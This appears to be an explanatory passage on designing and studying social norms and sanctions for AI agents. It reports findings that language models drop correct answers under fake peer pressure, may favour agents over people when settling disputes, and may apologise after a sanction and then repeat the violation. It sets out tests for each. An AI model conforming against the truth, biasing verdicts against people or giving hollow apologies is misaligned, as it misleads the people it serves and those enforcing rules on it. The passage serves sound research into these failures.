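The context requirement is hard to meet. When the researchers asked people which actions were called for in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to one scene. A norm's strength can be represented as a number from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required), with a range around it for uncertainty. An enforcer in a library could then respond with a hint to whispering, which people only frown upon, and with a warning to shouting.

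Malle and colleagues doubt that agents can learn all this by watching people. Obeying a prohibition often involves no visible action, and nobody receives praise for standing in a queue. Disapproval is informative but rarest in communities that follow their norms best. An agent that learns only which action brings the most reward also can't state the norm or recognise that two norms conflict. The researchers therefore recommend giving each agent a starting set of norms for its role, then letting it update them through instruction, observation, feedback and requests for advice.

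Language models have made part of this easier. As Leibo and colleagues point out, a model can already infer that a stray sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a stray phone. But the newcomers in *NormGym* struggled with unfamiliar local rules, so a designer should state those rules instead of relying on the model's general training.

### Norms that need not resemble human ones

These requirements suit agents that have to follow human norms, but they are a poor guide to the norms that agents may develop among themselves. Anagnou and Salge argue that if researchers look only for human capacities, such as shared intentions or an understanding of other minds, they will miss norms that machines sustain in other ways. Researchers should establish whether a group's behaviour meets the definition of a norm before investigating what produces it.

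A sanction can maintain a norm only if it affects something the agent acts as if it cares about, which Anagnou and Salge call a stake. Designers can put a stake in the prompt, for example by telling an agent to maximise its points. Other stakes come from training and may be unintended. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge review, language models often abandoned a correct answer when the prompt showed other participants all giving the same wrong one, even though those participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish the model. In another, five of six models conformed more when the prompt said, for instance, that their votes would be public or would count in a performance review. The models seem to have learned sensitivity to social pressure from human text, and other agents could exploit it.

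Experiments that specify every payoff cannot reveal such stakes. Anagnou and Salge propose giving agents realistic instructions without a score, comparing models before and after fine-tuning, and testing groups whose members can affect one another. An operator could also replay the logs of a running system with sanctioning disabled. If the agents still behave the same way, their behavior does not currently depend on sanctions.

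Preferences that models acquire in training could also bias enforcement against people. Anagnou and Salge cite evidence that language models prefer product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries written by language models more often than human raters do. A model that settles disputes between people and agents might favour the agents' statements. A platform could check for this bias by submitting the same complaint twice, once in a person's words and once in a model's, and comparing the verdicts.

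Human expectations can also mislead the people who impose sanctions. When a person apologises and promises to improve, others often assume the reprimand worked. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may apologise just as readily and then repeat the violation. They recommend measuring agents' behaviour after a sanction and ignoring what they say about it. If a harsher sanction produces only a longer apology, the designer needs to put something else at stake or block the act.
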